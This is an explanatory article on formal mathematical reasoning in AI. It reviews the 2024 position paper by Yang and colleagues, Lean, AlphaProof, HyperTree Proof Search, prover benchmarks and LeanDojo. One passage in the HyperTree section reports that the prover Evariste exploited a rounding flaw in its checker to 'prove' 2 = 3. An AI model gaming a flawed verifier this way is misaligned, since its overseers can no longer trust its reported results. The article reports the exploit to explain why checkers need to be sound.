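# The case for formal mathematical reasoning in AI: the 2024 position paper and the systems behind it

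## The position paper's argument for formal reasoning

Formal mathematical reasoning uses a language with a fixed grammar and rules of inference, so a computer can check every step. Most mathematics is informal, because mathematicians write prose mixed with symbols and trust the reader to fill in what they leave out. AI research began with formal reasoning. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, commonly considered the first AI program, proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. After the arrival of large language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of it, much of the effort shifted to informal mathematics. Researchers trained models on web pages, papers and worked solutions, much as they would on any other text.

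In December 2024, Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, argued for a partial return to formal systems, which they called "indispensable" if AI for mathematics is to get much further. The position paper, first released on the preprint server arXiv, defends a direction for research and reports no new experiment. Two of the seven researchers, Kaiyu Yang and Kristin Lauter, worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. The other five were at universities: Gabriel Poesia at Stanford, Jingxuan He and Dawn Song at Berkeley, Wenda Li at Edinburgh and Swarat Chaudhuri at the University of Texas at Austin. A revised version, *Position* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2025), gave software a larger part in the argument. It appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where Yang and colleagues presented it as a spotlight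 poster on 15 July.

### Lean, and a proof that 0 + n = n

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs as code and checking them automatically. Isabelle and Coq are examples, but Yang and colleagues use Lean for their explanations and illustrate it with a very simple theorem. Their Lean file defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number, defines addition as a recursive function, and then states the theorem that 0 + n = n for every natural number n.

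This looks too obvious to need a proof, but under the usual definition of addition it does need one. Write S(k) for the successor of k. The definition then has two clauses:

- m + 0 = m
- m + S(k) = S(m + k)

The first clause directly gives n + 0 = n. Neither clause can be applied to 0 + n while n is unknown, because the number on the right determines which clause applies.

The proof starts with the theorem as the first *goal*. A goal is a statement still to prove, together with the hypotheses available at that point. The user then enters a *tactic*, a single proof step. The natural choice here is induction on n, and Lean replaces the goal with two subgoals. One is 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the first clause, so the next tactic closes it. The other is 0 + S(k) = S(k), for which Lean supplies the hypothesis that 0 + k = k. The second clause turns the left side into S(0 + k), and the hypothesis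 turns that into S(k), which matches the right side. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. The proof forms a tree, with goals as nodes and tactics as edges.

Lean is a programming language in which the statement of a theorem is a type, as "integer" is in other languages, and a proof is an expression. Lean checks a proof by checking that the expression has that type, regardless of whether a person or a neural network chose the tactics. In most neural provers of the time, including Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, a network suggested tactics and a search algorithm tried them. Both people and models can use Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which held 82,847 definitions and 161,483 theorems at the end of 2024.

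Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why* that such a check establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. A file that defines addition incorrectly can still contain a correct proof about the operation it defines. Proof checkers can't determine faithfulness, which is whether the formal statement means what the informal one meant.

### The argument, step by step

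Yang and colleagues spread their case over several sections. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. Informal training has succeeded mostly on high-school mathematics, up to about the level of the AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination).
2. That kind of training needs large amounts of good data, and advanced mathematics has little.
3. The answers in advanced mathematics are mostly proofs, and nobody can mark a proof by comparing it with a number.
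4. Language models are poor judges of their own reasoning.
5. A formal system can check any proof in its language, and each check also gives a model something to learn from.
6. Therefore AI needs formal reasoning to get beyond school mathematics.

The paper's example of the informal recipe is NuminaMath, the model that won the first AIMO Progress Prize, a competition for AI systems, in July 2024. It solved 29 of 50 new high-school problems of intermediate difficulty. The organisers had kept the problems private, so the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. The team started from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, a language model with extra training on mathematical web pages, and trained it on step-by-step solutions from a collection of 860,000 problems. Finally, they trained it to interrupt its written reasoning and call a Python program for calculations that language models often get wrong,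 such as multiplying 162 by 731 or expanding (x + 2)⁸.

Each stage depended on collecting the right data, and the NuminaMath team's summary was "Good data is all you need". Collecting it is feasible for school mathematics, since problems and solutions are widely available online. For a new research problem, there is no stock of similar solved problems to collect.

The difficulty of grading comes from the same approach. The standard benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, asked for a number or an expression, which a program can compare with the right answer. Some researchers had tried to extend this method to advanced mathematics by choosing problems with numeric answers, as in FrontierMath. Yang and colleagues object that this departs from what mathematicians do. They note that almost every AIME problem has a numeric answer, but none of the Millennium Prize Problems does. Proofs can be hard for even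 experts to check, as the long controversy over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory shows, and language models tend to produce wrong steps that look right. Experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results on whether models could catch their own errors, and a growing number suggested that they did this badly without outside feedback.

### AlphaProof and the translation of mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the formal counterpart to NuminaMath. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score worth a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

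AlphaProof learned by trial and error on formal statements. To obtain enough of them, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million informal problems into Lean. Yang and colleagues report that this produced a hundred million formal statements. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the method in *Nature* as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, and the press release from Nature Asia (2025) put the number at 80 million. By either count, each informal problem yielded dozens of formal statements on average.

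The translations came without proofs, so the system had to find them itself. It tried to prove the statements, Lean checked the attempts, the successful proofs became new training data, and the improved system tried again. This loop is called expert iteration. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes how AlphaProof repeated it on a small scale for especially hard problems, training on the problem and variants of it. The method deliberately resembles that of game-playing programs. The rules of chess or Go determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times without a human teacher, and Lean can likewise check whether a proof is finished. Yang and colleagues make the same comparison but note that a Go player chooses from a finite list of moves, while a proof has infinitely many possible steps.

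Much of the paper's case depends on *autoformalization*, the translation of informal mathematics into formal mathematics. Some statements are easy to translate. The formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers can be written in Lean almost symbol by symbol. "Every finite group of odd order is solvable" is much harder, because the translator must find or invent a formal definition for each notion in the sentence. In an early experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, a language model translated about 30% of competition statements correctly into formal language. The same model managed over 70% when translating from formal to informal, and on harder material. There was also no good automatic test of whether a translation was correct, since a translation can compile without error and still mean the wrong thing.

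Mistranslated problems mattered surprisingly little for AlphaProof's training. A mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, and the system tried both to prove and to disprove each one, so it could learn from statements that no one had intended. Mistranslation matters a great deal when someone wants the answer to a particular question, and for the Olympiad itself human experts translated the problems by hand. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits Lean's checking with "completely eliminating" hallucination in AlphaProof's output. That is true of the proofs, but it is true of the answers only as far as people wrote the formal statements correctly.

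Newer systems have surpassed both. Agents working in Lean have since solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). Autoformalization has advanced even further. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports formalizing several research-level results in Lean with collaborators within two or three weeks. The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the equations of fluid flow took roughly 48 hours and came to 414,000 lines of code, and a 145-page paper of Armstrong's own took about 36 hours.

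### Principles and bets

Some steps of the argument do not depend on what AI systems can do. Proofs by their nature have to be marked differently from numerical answers, and a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs because people build it that way. However, a prover's failure to find a proof does not show that the statement is false. Since theorem proving in any sufficiently expressive formal system is undecidable, no procedure can remove that uncertainty in general.

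Yang and colleagues' argument about data scarcity needs two claims to hold. The first, that a field may have little novel research left by the time it has plentiful data, is close to true by definition. The second is that a model with few examples from a field will do badly there. Whether it does depends on how far skill in one part of mathematics carries over to another, which only experiment can show.

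The remaining steps of the argument depend on the state of AI in 2024 and may not hold as the technology changes. The AIME ceiling and the finding that models judge their own work badly both described models at that time. The authors acknowledged that rigorous checking by informal means was still an open question. They also did not claim to know whether the approach behind OpenAI's o1, which used more computation for reasoning when answering and already did impressively on the AIME, would work on advanced mathematics.

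This last admission is hard to reconcile with the word "indispensable". The premises show that a formal system can supply feedback and a test of correctness. To show that AI cannot do without one, they would also have to show that nothing else supplies these things well enough, and the authors had just said that the evidence on that point was incomplete. If a model reasoning in prose became a good enough judge of proofs, formal checking would still be more certain, and better for many purposes, but it would not be indispensable.

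Yang and colleagues concede that formal reasoning also suffers from a scarcity of data. The Proof Pile, a dataset that gathers proofs from six formal languages, held only about 500 MB of them, orders of magnitude less than the Python code on GitHub. They answer that a formal system lets a model generate its own data, as AlphaProof did. But AlphaProof started from a million problems written by humans, and research mathematics has no such supply. For research, they suggest that systems will have to invent their own conjectures. Minimo, the only such system they describe in any detail, did this from a few dozen axioms, but its improvement began to level off within five rounds. The gains from expert iteration also tended to shrink after a few rounds, even with unlimited feedback.

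Finally, the position paper proposes using formal reasoning alongside informal reasoning, not in place of it. A model would reason in prose and pass selected steps to Lean, which would suit problems that resist complete formalization, such as many in combinatorics. Its authors knew of no system that worked this way in 2024. Announcing the paper in a chat thread for Lean users that December, Yang (2024) first described it as advocating formal reasoning, then added that combining the two approaches would play an important part in future AI, for verifiable code as well as mathematics.

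### Six levels and a forecast

To measure progress, Yang and colleagues borrow an idea from self-driving cars and grade theorem proving by levels of automation.

| Level | Capability | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checking formal proofs | Proof assistants already did this |
| 1 | Suggesting lemmas, definitions or steps to a human | Search engines for Lean's library, such as Moogle and Loogle |
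| 2 | Closing particular kinds of goal with tactics that humans program | Tactics such as `omega`, for a large class of equalities and inequalities |
| 3 | Proving simple theorems in any domain | Most neural provers; benchmarks included LeanDojo and miniF2F, a set of 488 school-competition problems |
| 4 | Planning and completing formalization projects alone | No benchmark |
| 5 | Solving problems and discovering mathematics beyond the human level | Out of reach, with no agreed way to measure it |

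The widest gap in the table is between Levels 3 and 4. In a Level 3 benchmark, someone else has already chosen the definitions and stated the theorem, and the theorem is usually known to be true because a human has proved it. People working on a formalization project start with none of this help. They must choose among definitions that are equivalent on paper but differ greatly in how easy they are to work with. In Lean's kind of logic, for instance, it is easier to build the real numbers from Cauchy sequences (sequences whose terms draw ever closer together) than from Dedekind cuts (divisions of the rational numbers into a lower and an upper part).

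Unlike Levels 0 to 4, which describe work inside a proof assistant, Level 5 describes a mathematical achievement, and its wording does not require a proof assistant. A system that solved a famous open problem in ordinary prose would seem to qualify without having passed through the lower levels.

Yang and colleagues expect that if AI ever makes mathematical discoveries on its own, it will make them in a formal system, because checking its output would otherwise take too much work. This is a good reason, since mathematicians already struggle to referee each other's hardest proofs, and a machine can produce proofs far faster than people can read them.

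But this reason supports a weaker forecast than the one they make. The effort of checking proofs is a reason to require a formal proof at the end, however the argument was discovered. A model could find an argument in prose and then translate it into Lean, and the reader could rely on the proof just as safely. In 2024 this was a weak objection, because translation was so laborious that a system might as well have worked formally from the start. At the speeds Armstrong reports, translation adds a day or two. The forecast therefore depended on autoformalization staying difficult, though they didn't quite say so, and elsewhere in the same paper they urged the field to make it easy.

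### From mathematics to software

The second half of the case for formal reasoning concerns programs. Engineers can specify in a formal language what software must do and then prove that the code does it. They have done so for compilers, file systems and cryptographic code, but with great effort. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer), took more than 20 person-years, and the specifications and proofs run to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Yang and colleagues hope that AI can reduce this labor enough to make verification practical for ordinary software. They also see a growing need for it, since language models now write code that can be buggy and insecure. They propose that a model produce the program and the proof of its correctness together.

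In the first version of the paper, verification came second to mathematics, and the abstract opened by calling AI for mathematics crucial for "AI-driven discovery in science, engineering, and beyond". For the 2025 ICML version, Yang and colleagues changed the phrase to "AI-driven system design and verification". They also changed the main claim. In 2024 they had called formal reasoning indispensable for taking AI for mathematics to the next level; now they called it an indispensable component of future AI for mathematics, formal verification and "verifiable generation", meaning code generated with a proof of its correctness. They removed from the abstract the remark that the field had reached an inflection point.

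The new emphasis arguably strengthens the argument. A mathematician who reads an informal proof often wants to understand it and may accept one that is convincing but incomplete, while the user of a kernel wants to know that it will not fail. But proofs about software tend to be repetitive, with many cases, and someone has to maintain them as the code changes. Models were also weak at writing these proofs in 2024. GPT-4o proved about 35% of the properties in miniCodeProps, a benchmark of simple properties of small programs.

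Faithfulness is also harder to secure here. A theorem in research mathematics usually concerns objects that many people have studied and that Mathlib often already defines, whereas a specification concerns a single program. A faulty program can satisfy a specification that is too weak, and a correct program may fail one that is too strong. Yang and colleagues therefore put help with writing and debugging specifications at the top of their scale for software, above the verification of entire projects. The growing importance of specifications was also one of the main topics when Lorica (2026) interviewed Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, about AI-written code in October 2026, in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*. The one exception is when a model translates an existing program into another language, such as from C to Rust, because the old program serves as a complete specification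 for the new one.

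## HyperTree Proof Search: learning from a proof checker's feedback

One premise of the position paper is that feedback from a formal system can be used to train a model as well as to check its work. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), a team mostly from Meta, had tested this two and a half years earlier in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. It presented a search algorithm and Evariste, a prover that used the algorithm and learned from its own searches.

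The team ran Evariste in three formal systems: Lean, Metamath and Equations. Metamath's only rule is to substitute expressions for variables, so even proving 2 + 2 = 4 takes several steps. The team wrote Equations themselves, for proving inequalities and identities such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh(x)³ − 3cosh(x).

### How proving differs from chess

The algorithm adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches mainly the promising lines. Several of the assumptions behind this approach don't hold in theorem proving.

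AlphaZero can consider every legal move, but a prover has unlimited possible tactics, so it has to sample some from a language model. If every sampled tactic fails, the failures don't indicate which tactics to try next.

AlphaZero can also concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies, but when a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, the prover must prove all of them. If one subgoal looks easy but is impossible to prove, the whole attempt fails.

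Finally, a single bad tactic can turn a true goal into a false one, whereas a chess player can often still win after a weak move. Suppose the goal is 1 + 5 ≤ 4 + 3. A tactic may validly reduce it to 1 ≤ 4 and 5 ≤ 3, since the two together would imply it. But 5 ≤ 3 is false, and if the goal had variables instead of numbers, a prover could devote much of its search to a false subgoal without detecting the problem.

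### One pass of the search

Evariste uses a single network of 600 million parameters for two jobs. As the *policy*, it reads a goal and proposes tactics. As the *critic*, it estimates the probability that the system can prove the goal. The search builds a graph of goals and tactics, and for each tactic t at each goal g it keeps two running figures. N(g,t) is the number of passes that have used the tactic, and W(g,t) is the sum of the values those passes returned. The estimated value of the tactic is the average:

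Q(g,t) = W(g,t) / N(g,t)

Each pass begins with **selection**. Starting from the theorem, the search picks a tactic, then picks a tactic for every subgoal it produces, and continues until it reaches goals that it has not yet explored. An AlphaZero-style search follows one path down the tree, whereas this one selects a whole partial proof, and closing all its leaves would prove the theorem. In Lean and Metamath the search chooses the tactic with the highest score:

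Q(g,t) + c · P(t|g) · √(ΣN(g,·)) / (1 + N(g,t))

Here P(t|g) is the policy's probability for the tactic, c is a constant, and the sum runs over all tactics at g. The second term shrinks as a tactic collects visits, so results gradually outweigh the policy's first guess. An untried tactic starts with a Q of 0.5. (The full formula also counts passes still in progress, because the search runs several at once.)

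In the next step, **expansion**, the policy samples tactics for every leaf, the proof assistant runs them, and the search adds the resulting subgoals to the graph. A tactic that leaves no subgoals solves its goal. If every tactic fails on a goal, the goal is invalid, and the search removes the tactics that led to it.

The last step is **back-propagation**. A solved leaf has the value 1 and an invalid leaf 0, and the critic supplies a value for any other leaf. Going back up the tree, the value of each goal is the product of its subgoals' values:

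v(g) = ∏ v(subgoals of g)

In Lample and colleagues' example, a tactic reduces the theorem g to g0 and g1. A second tactic reduces g0 to g2 and g3, and a third reduces g1 to g4. Expansion solves g2, so its value is 1. The critic gives g3 a value of 0.1. The paper gives no number for g4, so we assume 0.5. The search must have used the tactic at g before, since g0 and g1 already have tactics of their own; we assume it did so once, with a value of 0.15.

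| Goal | Value in this pass | N | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g0 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| g1 | 0.5 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| g | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 1 → 2 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.10 |

The hard subgoal g3 lowers the value of the whole branch, so an untried tactic at g, which starts at 0.5, now looks better. If a later pass solves g3 and the other branch stays at 0.5, it returns 0.5 to the root and Q rises to 0.70/3, or about 0.23. These estimates only direct the search. A proof is complete when every leaf of some tree is solved.

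Multiplying the values treats the subgoals as independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity, though subgoals often depend on each other. If two subgoals each have a value of 0.5 because both need the same difficult lemma, the product is 0.25, but the real chance of proving both is closer to 0.5 because a system that finds the lemma will prove both. Lean also permits a stronger dependence, in which a tactic reduces a ≤ c to a ≤ b and b ≤ c while leaving b open. Each subgoal is trivial by itself, but both must use the same b. Evariste detects open terms that subgoals share and keeps those subgoals together.

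### Training during the search

Evariste first learned from human proofs, which for Lean meant 144,000 pairs of goals and tactics from Mathlib. Then many copies of it searched for proofs in parallel while other machines trained the network on the results.

The policy learns only from successful searches, and only the tactics in the smallest proof of the theorem, measured by the number of steps or, in Lean, by running time. The critic learns from both successful and failed searches. Its target is 1 for a solved goal and 0 for an invalid one. For an unsolved goal that the search visited often enough, the target is the Q of its best tactic. In the example above, the target for g would be 0.10 if the search stopped at that point and still preferred the same tactic.

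GPT-f, an earlier prover from OpenAI, used expert iteration, which AlphaProof later adopted. Expert iteration works in rounds, and every search in a round uses the same version of the model. In Lample and colleagues' *online training*, the copies of the model running searches instead fetched new weights every five minutes. When the team lengthened that interval to one hour or six hours on Equations, the system learned more slowly and ended up worse. In the main experiment, the system proved 91.3% of the Equations identities, while a model without online training never exceeded 36% with a similar number of attempts, so extra attempts don't explain the gains from training.

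The choice of training examples mattered more than the critic. On Equations, the system scored 78.1% when trained on only the smallest proofs of each solved goal and 40.6% when trained on all proofs of those goals. First proofs could be very roundabout. For example, the system's first proof of cos(2x) = 1 − 2sin(x)² had 130 steps, and its best had 27. On the Metamath validation set, the system scored 68.6% with the critic and 64.8% without. A critic trained to score every unsolved goal as 0 did worse on Equations than no critic, presumably because many of those goals were provable and the search had not finished them.

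This training depends on the checker being right. Early versions of Equations used approximate arithmetic to check facts about numbers, and Evariste found a "proof" that 2 = 3. It applied exponentials and a minus sign to both sides until the computer rounded each to zero. The team then restricted these checks to exact arithmetic on fractions. Lean is far more robust, but software around it can still fail. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that a standard tool for interacting with Lean accepted some invalid proofs, and they recheck, as standalone Lean code, every proof their prover finds.

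### What the scores measured

The paper's main results are proof rates of 82.6% on Metamath and 42% on miniF2F-curriculum, a set of 327 statements without proofs. Both are cumulative rates, which count a statement if Evariste proved it at least once during online training. Because Evariste trained by attempting these statements, the rates don't measure how well it would do on theorems it had never seen.

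On unseen Metamath theorems, online training raised pass@32 from 61.2% to 72.4%. The gain was larger on statements the system had practised on. At pass@8, online training raised the share proved from 61.0% to 81.0% on the validation statements, which were used for practice, and from 55.8% to 65.6% on the test statements.

Evariste proved 41.0% of the miniF2F test set at pass@64, compared with 36.6% for GPT-f. This version of Evariste was trained on miniF2F's validation statements, while GPT-f was not. A version trained instead on the same curriculum as GPT-f proved 40.6%, still higher than GPT-f's score.

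A cumulative rate is still useful to someone with a fixed list of statements to prove. AlphaProof's later practice on variants of a single Olympiad problem follows the same logic.

The Lean experiments used 232 A100 graphics processors, and each of the 200 that ran searches also had 48 processor cores to run Lean. The 41.0% model took 1,360 A100-days to train, compared with 2,000 for GPT-f. Evariste reached 38.9% after one day of training, or about 230 A100-days. The model trained only on human proofs scored 35.3% after 50 A100-days, so feedback from Lean added 5.7 percentage points but required 27 times as much computing. Lample and colleagues concluded that searching for proofs of existing statements would probably not supply enough data in the long run, and that future systems would need to generate new theorems.

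### Step by step or all at once

In whole-proof generation, a language model writes the complete Lean proof without search, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Many people believed that working step by step made better use of scarce data, but in 2024 Yang and colleagues knew of no systematic comparison of the two approaches.

*AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a step-by-step prover can reuse a goal it has already explored, while writing the whole proof is fast and needs no contact with Lean along the way. But a whole-proof model must work out for itself what remains to prove after each step. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this drawback with a competition problem in which f(n) = n − 3 when n is at least 1000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) otherwise, and the task is to prove that f(84) = 997. The paper's step-by-step prover, BFS-Prover-V2,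 closed the goal with one simplification tactic, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a whole-proof system, wrote more than 2,000 lines that worked through the values one at a time. Xin, Zheng and colleagues chose the example to favour their own method, and a long proof is just as valid as a short one.

Whole-proof systems have nevertheless achieved many of the highest scores. ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 miniF2F test problems in July 2025, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), though it refines its proofs over many rounds with heavy use of Lean's feedback. Smaller models have also improved quickly. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reaper-1, which uses tree search instead and has only 1.7 billion parameters, reached 79.9% in November 2026.

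| System | Method | Parameters | Budget per problem | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evariste (2022) | Tree search | 0.6 billion | 64 searches | 41.0% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 (2025) | Tree search | 32 billion | Cumulative over runs | 86.1% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 with a planner (2025) | Tree search, with Gemini 2.5 Pro proposing lemmas | 32 billion, plus Gemini | Cumulative over runs | 95.1% |
| Reaper-1 (2026) | Tree search | 1.7 billion, plus an 8-billion premise selector | 32 searches of up to 8,192 passes | 79.9% |
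| Kimina-Prover-RL | Whole proofs | 1.7 billion | 32 proofs | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | Whole proofs | 671 billion | 8,192 proofs | 88.9% |
| Pythagoras-Prover (2026) | Whole proofs | 32 billion | 32 proofs | 89.8% |
| Pythagoras-Prover (2026) | Whole proofs | 32 billion | 2,048 proofs | 93.0% |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | Whole proofs, refined with Lean's feedback | Undisclosed | No fixed total | 99.6% |

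The success of whole-proof generation weakens the belief that a prover has to consult Lean after every tactic. It does not count against formal reasoning in general, because these systems also need Lean to check their proofs, and many train on the results.

The budgets in the table are not directly comparable. For a tree search, *MathAdv* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts by the number of tactics sampled at each expansion and by the number of expansions. One 2024 prover, which scored 65.9%, had a budget of 256 × 32 × 600, so it could try 4.9 million tactics on a single theorem. A tactic may be only a few words long, while Pythagoras-Prover can write up to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one attempt. The models also differ in size, and their developers used different versions of Lean and sometimes corrected versions of the benchmark.

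Reaper-1 and Kimina-Prover-RL are the closest match, since both have 1.7 billion parameters and 32 attempts. Reaper-1 leads by 3.3 percentage points, or eight problems, but it uses a separate 8-billion-parameter model to pick useful lemmas from Mathlib. When Wang and colleagues replaced that model with a simple rule-based selector, Reaper-1's score fell to 75.8%, slightly below Kimina's. This test is a little unfair to Reaper-1, which had trained with the better selector, but it means that Reaper-1's lead can't show that tree search is better.

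Their other tests suggest that the search contributed less by the end of training. Raising the limit from 512 passes to 8,192 solved only seven more problems, 195 instead of 188. Switching off the value estimates, the counterpart of Evariste's critic, reduced the total by two. Lample and colleagues had removed their critic during training as well as testing, so their larger drop is not directly comparable. Most of the improvement came from learning. Before reinforcement learning, in which Reaper-1 trained on proofs from its own searches, it solved 62.3% of the problems. This stage took 60 A100-days, less than a twentieth of what Evariste used, though Reaper-1 started from a language model that others had trained with far more computation.

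Training also led Reaper-1 to write fewer, longer tactics. On problems it solved both before and after training, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. Wang and colleagues' training method penalizes the model for each tactic, however much that tactic does, and they found that the model increasingly combined several operations into one. Each tactic then becomes a small piece of proof, which moves the prover toward whole-proof generation.

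Several whole-proof systems now read Lean's error messages and repair failed proofs. *Compile to Compress* (2026) explicitly treats this process as a tree search, with fresh attempts as new branches from the root and repairs as deeper nodes. BFS-Prover-V2 instead uses a general-purpose model as a planner to break the theorem into lemmas, and its step-by-step prover searches for a proof of each.

miniF2F is also too easy now to separate the best systems. When Leang and colleagues altered its problems, every model they tested did worse, and their own 32-billion-parameter model fell from 89.8% to 85.0%. On PutnamBench, a collection of university-level competition problems, whole-proof generation has the clearer lead. Reaper-1 solved 21 of 660 problems with 32 attempts each, while Pythagoras-Prover solved 48 of 672 with the same number.

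In October 2026, Kripner and Straka still considered it an open question how small models that use search compare with large language models at equal compute. Their own prover, which belongs to the same family as Evariste, scored 50.8% on miniF2F with roughly a ninetieth of Evariste's compute, and they released everything needed to rebuild it. They note that whole-proof provers and most recent step-by-step provers start from large pretrained models, and that pretraining alone can take about a thousand times as much compute as their entire project. Whether tree search looks efficient therefore depends heavily on whether pretraining is counted.

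## LeanDojo and LeanAgent: open tools, retrieval and growing libraries

In 2023, few people outside large companies could have repeated an experiment like Evariste's. Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) reported in *LeanDojo* that none of the existing provers based on language models was open source. All of them used private pretraining data, and some needed thousands of GPU days. Kaiyu Yang, who later led the position paper, and a team from Nvidia and several universities released an open alternative: software for working with Lean, a benchmark built from Mathlib, and a prover called ReProver that took five days to train on one GPU.

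### Getting data out of Lean

Lean source code leaves out much of what a prover could learn from. One of the team's examples is the theorem that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of n and n is n. The definition of gcd follows Euclid's algorithm and has two clauses:

- gcd(0, y) = y
- gcd(x + 1, y) = gcd(y mod (x + 1), x + 1)

The proof has five tactics. The first splits the theorem into two goals, one for n = 0 and one for n = k + 1. Unfolding the definition closes the first goal. In the second, unfolding turns gcd(k + 1, k + 1) into gcd((k + 1) mod (k + 1), k + 1). The library theorem `mod_self`, which states that n mod n = 0, reduces this to gcd(0, k + 1), and another, `gcd_zero_left`, finishes the proof.

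A person working in Lean sees the goal change after each tactic, but the file contains only the tactics. LeanDojo therefore saves the goals before and after each tactic. It also records which files import which, and identifies the *premises* of each proof, the existing theorems and definitions that the proof uses.

Premises were the hardest part. The proof above contains only the short name `mod_self`. Several theorems can share a short name, and Lean works out the right one from context. Yang and colleagues modified Lean to record the full name, `nat.mod_self`, and where the library defines it. They used this modified version only to collect data, so a mistake in it could not make Lean accept a false proof.

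LeanDojo extracted 98,734 theorems with their proofs, along with 130,262 premises, from the October 2023 version of Mathlib. About 59% of the 217,776 tactics in those proofs use at least one premise.

### Running tactics reliably

LeanDojo also lets a program interact with Lean as a person would. The command `initialize` takes a theorem and returns the first goal. The command `run_tac` takes the current goals and a tactic, and returns the new goals, an error, or confirmation that the proof is complete.

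An earlier tool, lean-gym, did the same job but rejected 21.1% of the correct human proofs that Yang and colleagues gave it. It did so because it mishandled namespaces, which Lean uses to group names. Inside the namespace `buffer`, for example, a proof can use the short name `read` for `buffer.read`. But lean-gym opened the namespace without placing the theorem inside it, and Lean gives a namespace's own names priority only for theorems inside it. The name `read` then referred to a different function, and the proof failed.

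LeanDojo avoids this by inserting its own code at the proof's location in the original file. It rejected 1.4% of the same proofs, and lean-gym had rejected all of those too.

Wrongly rejecting a correct proof is the opposite of the fault that let Evariste "prove" that 2 = 3. It can't make a false theorem look true, but it lowers a prover's measured score. It also distorts training, because the prover gets no credit for some of its correct proofs.

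### How ReProver finds and uses premises

Mathlib is far too large to fit into a language model's input. Earlier provers saw only the current goal, so they had to memorize the names of useful lemmas during training. They could not learn the name of a lemma that was missing from the training data. ReProver, short for Retrieval-Augmented Prover, searches the library for premises before it writes each tactic:

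1. **Embed the goal.** A neural network f converts the text of the goal, s, into a list of numbers, or vector. The same network has already converted every premise, p, so ReProver can reuse those vectors for each new goal.
2. **Restrict the candidates.** A Lean proof can use only what comes earlier in its own file or in files that it imports. LeanDojo works out which premises qualify, which cuts the average number of candidates from 130,262 to 33,160.
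3. **Rank them.** ReProver sorts the candidates by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction: cos(s, p) = f(s)·f(p) / (‖f(s)‖ ‖f(p)‖).
4. **Add the best to the input.** ReProver takes the top 100 premises and joins them to the goal. The input has a length limit, so only about 10 to 15 of them fit.
5. **Generate tactics.** A second network reads the combined text and proposes 64 tactics.
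6. **Search.** Lean runs the tactics, and ReProver continues from the goal that it reached by the most probable sequence of tactics. Two tactics with probabilities of 0.5 each rank equally with one of 0.25. Unlike Evariste, it has no critic.

To train the first network, Yang and colleagues paired each goal with one premise from the human proof and three wrong ones. They minimized the squared error between the network's similarity scores and the targets, which were 1 for a correct premise and 0 for a wrong one. If the network gave the correct premise a similarity of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.6, the squared errors would be 0.09 and 0.36. They trained on eight goals at a time, comparing each goal with all 32 premises in the group.

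At first the team chose the wrong premises at random. These were too easy to rule out, and the trained network often retrieved a wrong premise from the correct one's file. The team then took one of the three wrong premises from the same file as the correct premise. Such *hard negatives* force the network to distinguish similar theorems, such as two facts about remainders.

When the network was trained with only random negatives, its first ten suggestions included 33.1% of the premises used in the human proofs. Hard negatives raised this to 38.4%, while a standard word-matching method reached 17.2%. Restricting the search to accessible premises helped less, raising the figure from 36.2% to 38.4%. Even the best version left more than 60% of these premises out of its top ten, so the tactic generator must often have relied on memory or found another proof.

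### What the two test sets measured

Mathlib contains many blocks of nearly identical theorems. For example, two theorems about the conjugate of a product of quaternions (a four-dimensional extension of the complex numbers) have the same one-line proof. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can copy the proof.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested ReProver on two splits of the benchmark, each with 2,000 test theorems. One split was random. In the other, every test proof used at least one premise that appeared in no training proof. Each prover had one attempt of up to ten minutes per theorem.

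| Prover | Random split, pass@1 | Unseen-premise split, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a Mathlib tactic with fixed heuristics | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

ReProver's score falls by almost half on the second split. Yang and colleagues argue that earlier papers overestimated their provers' abilities by testing them on random splits, where memorization can raise scores.

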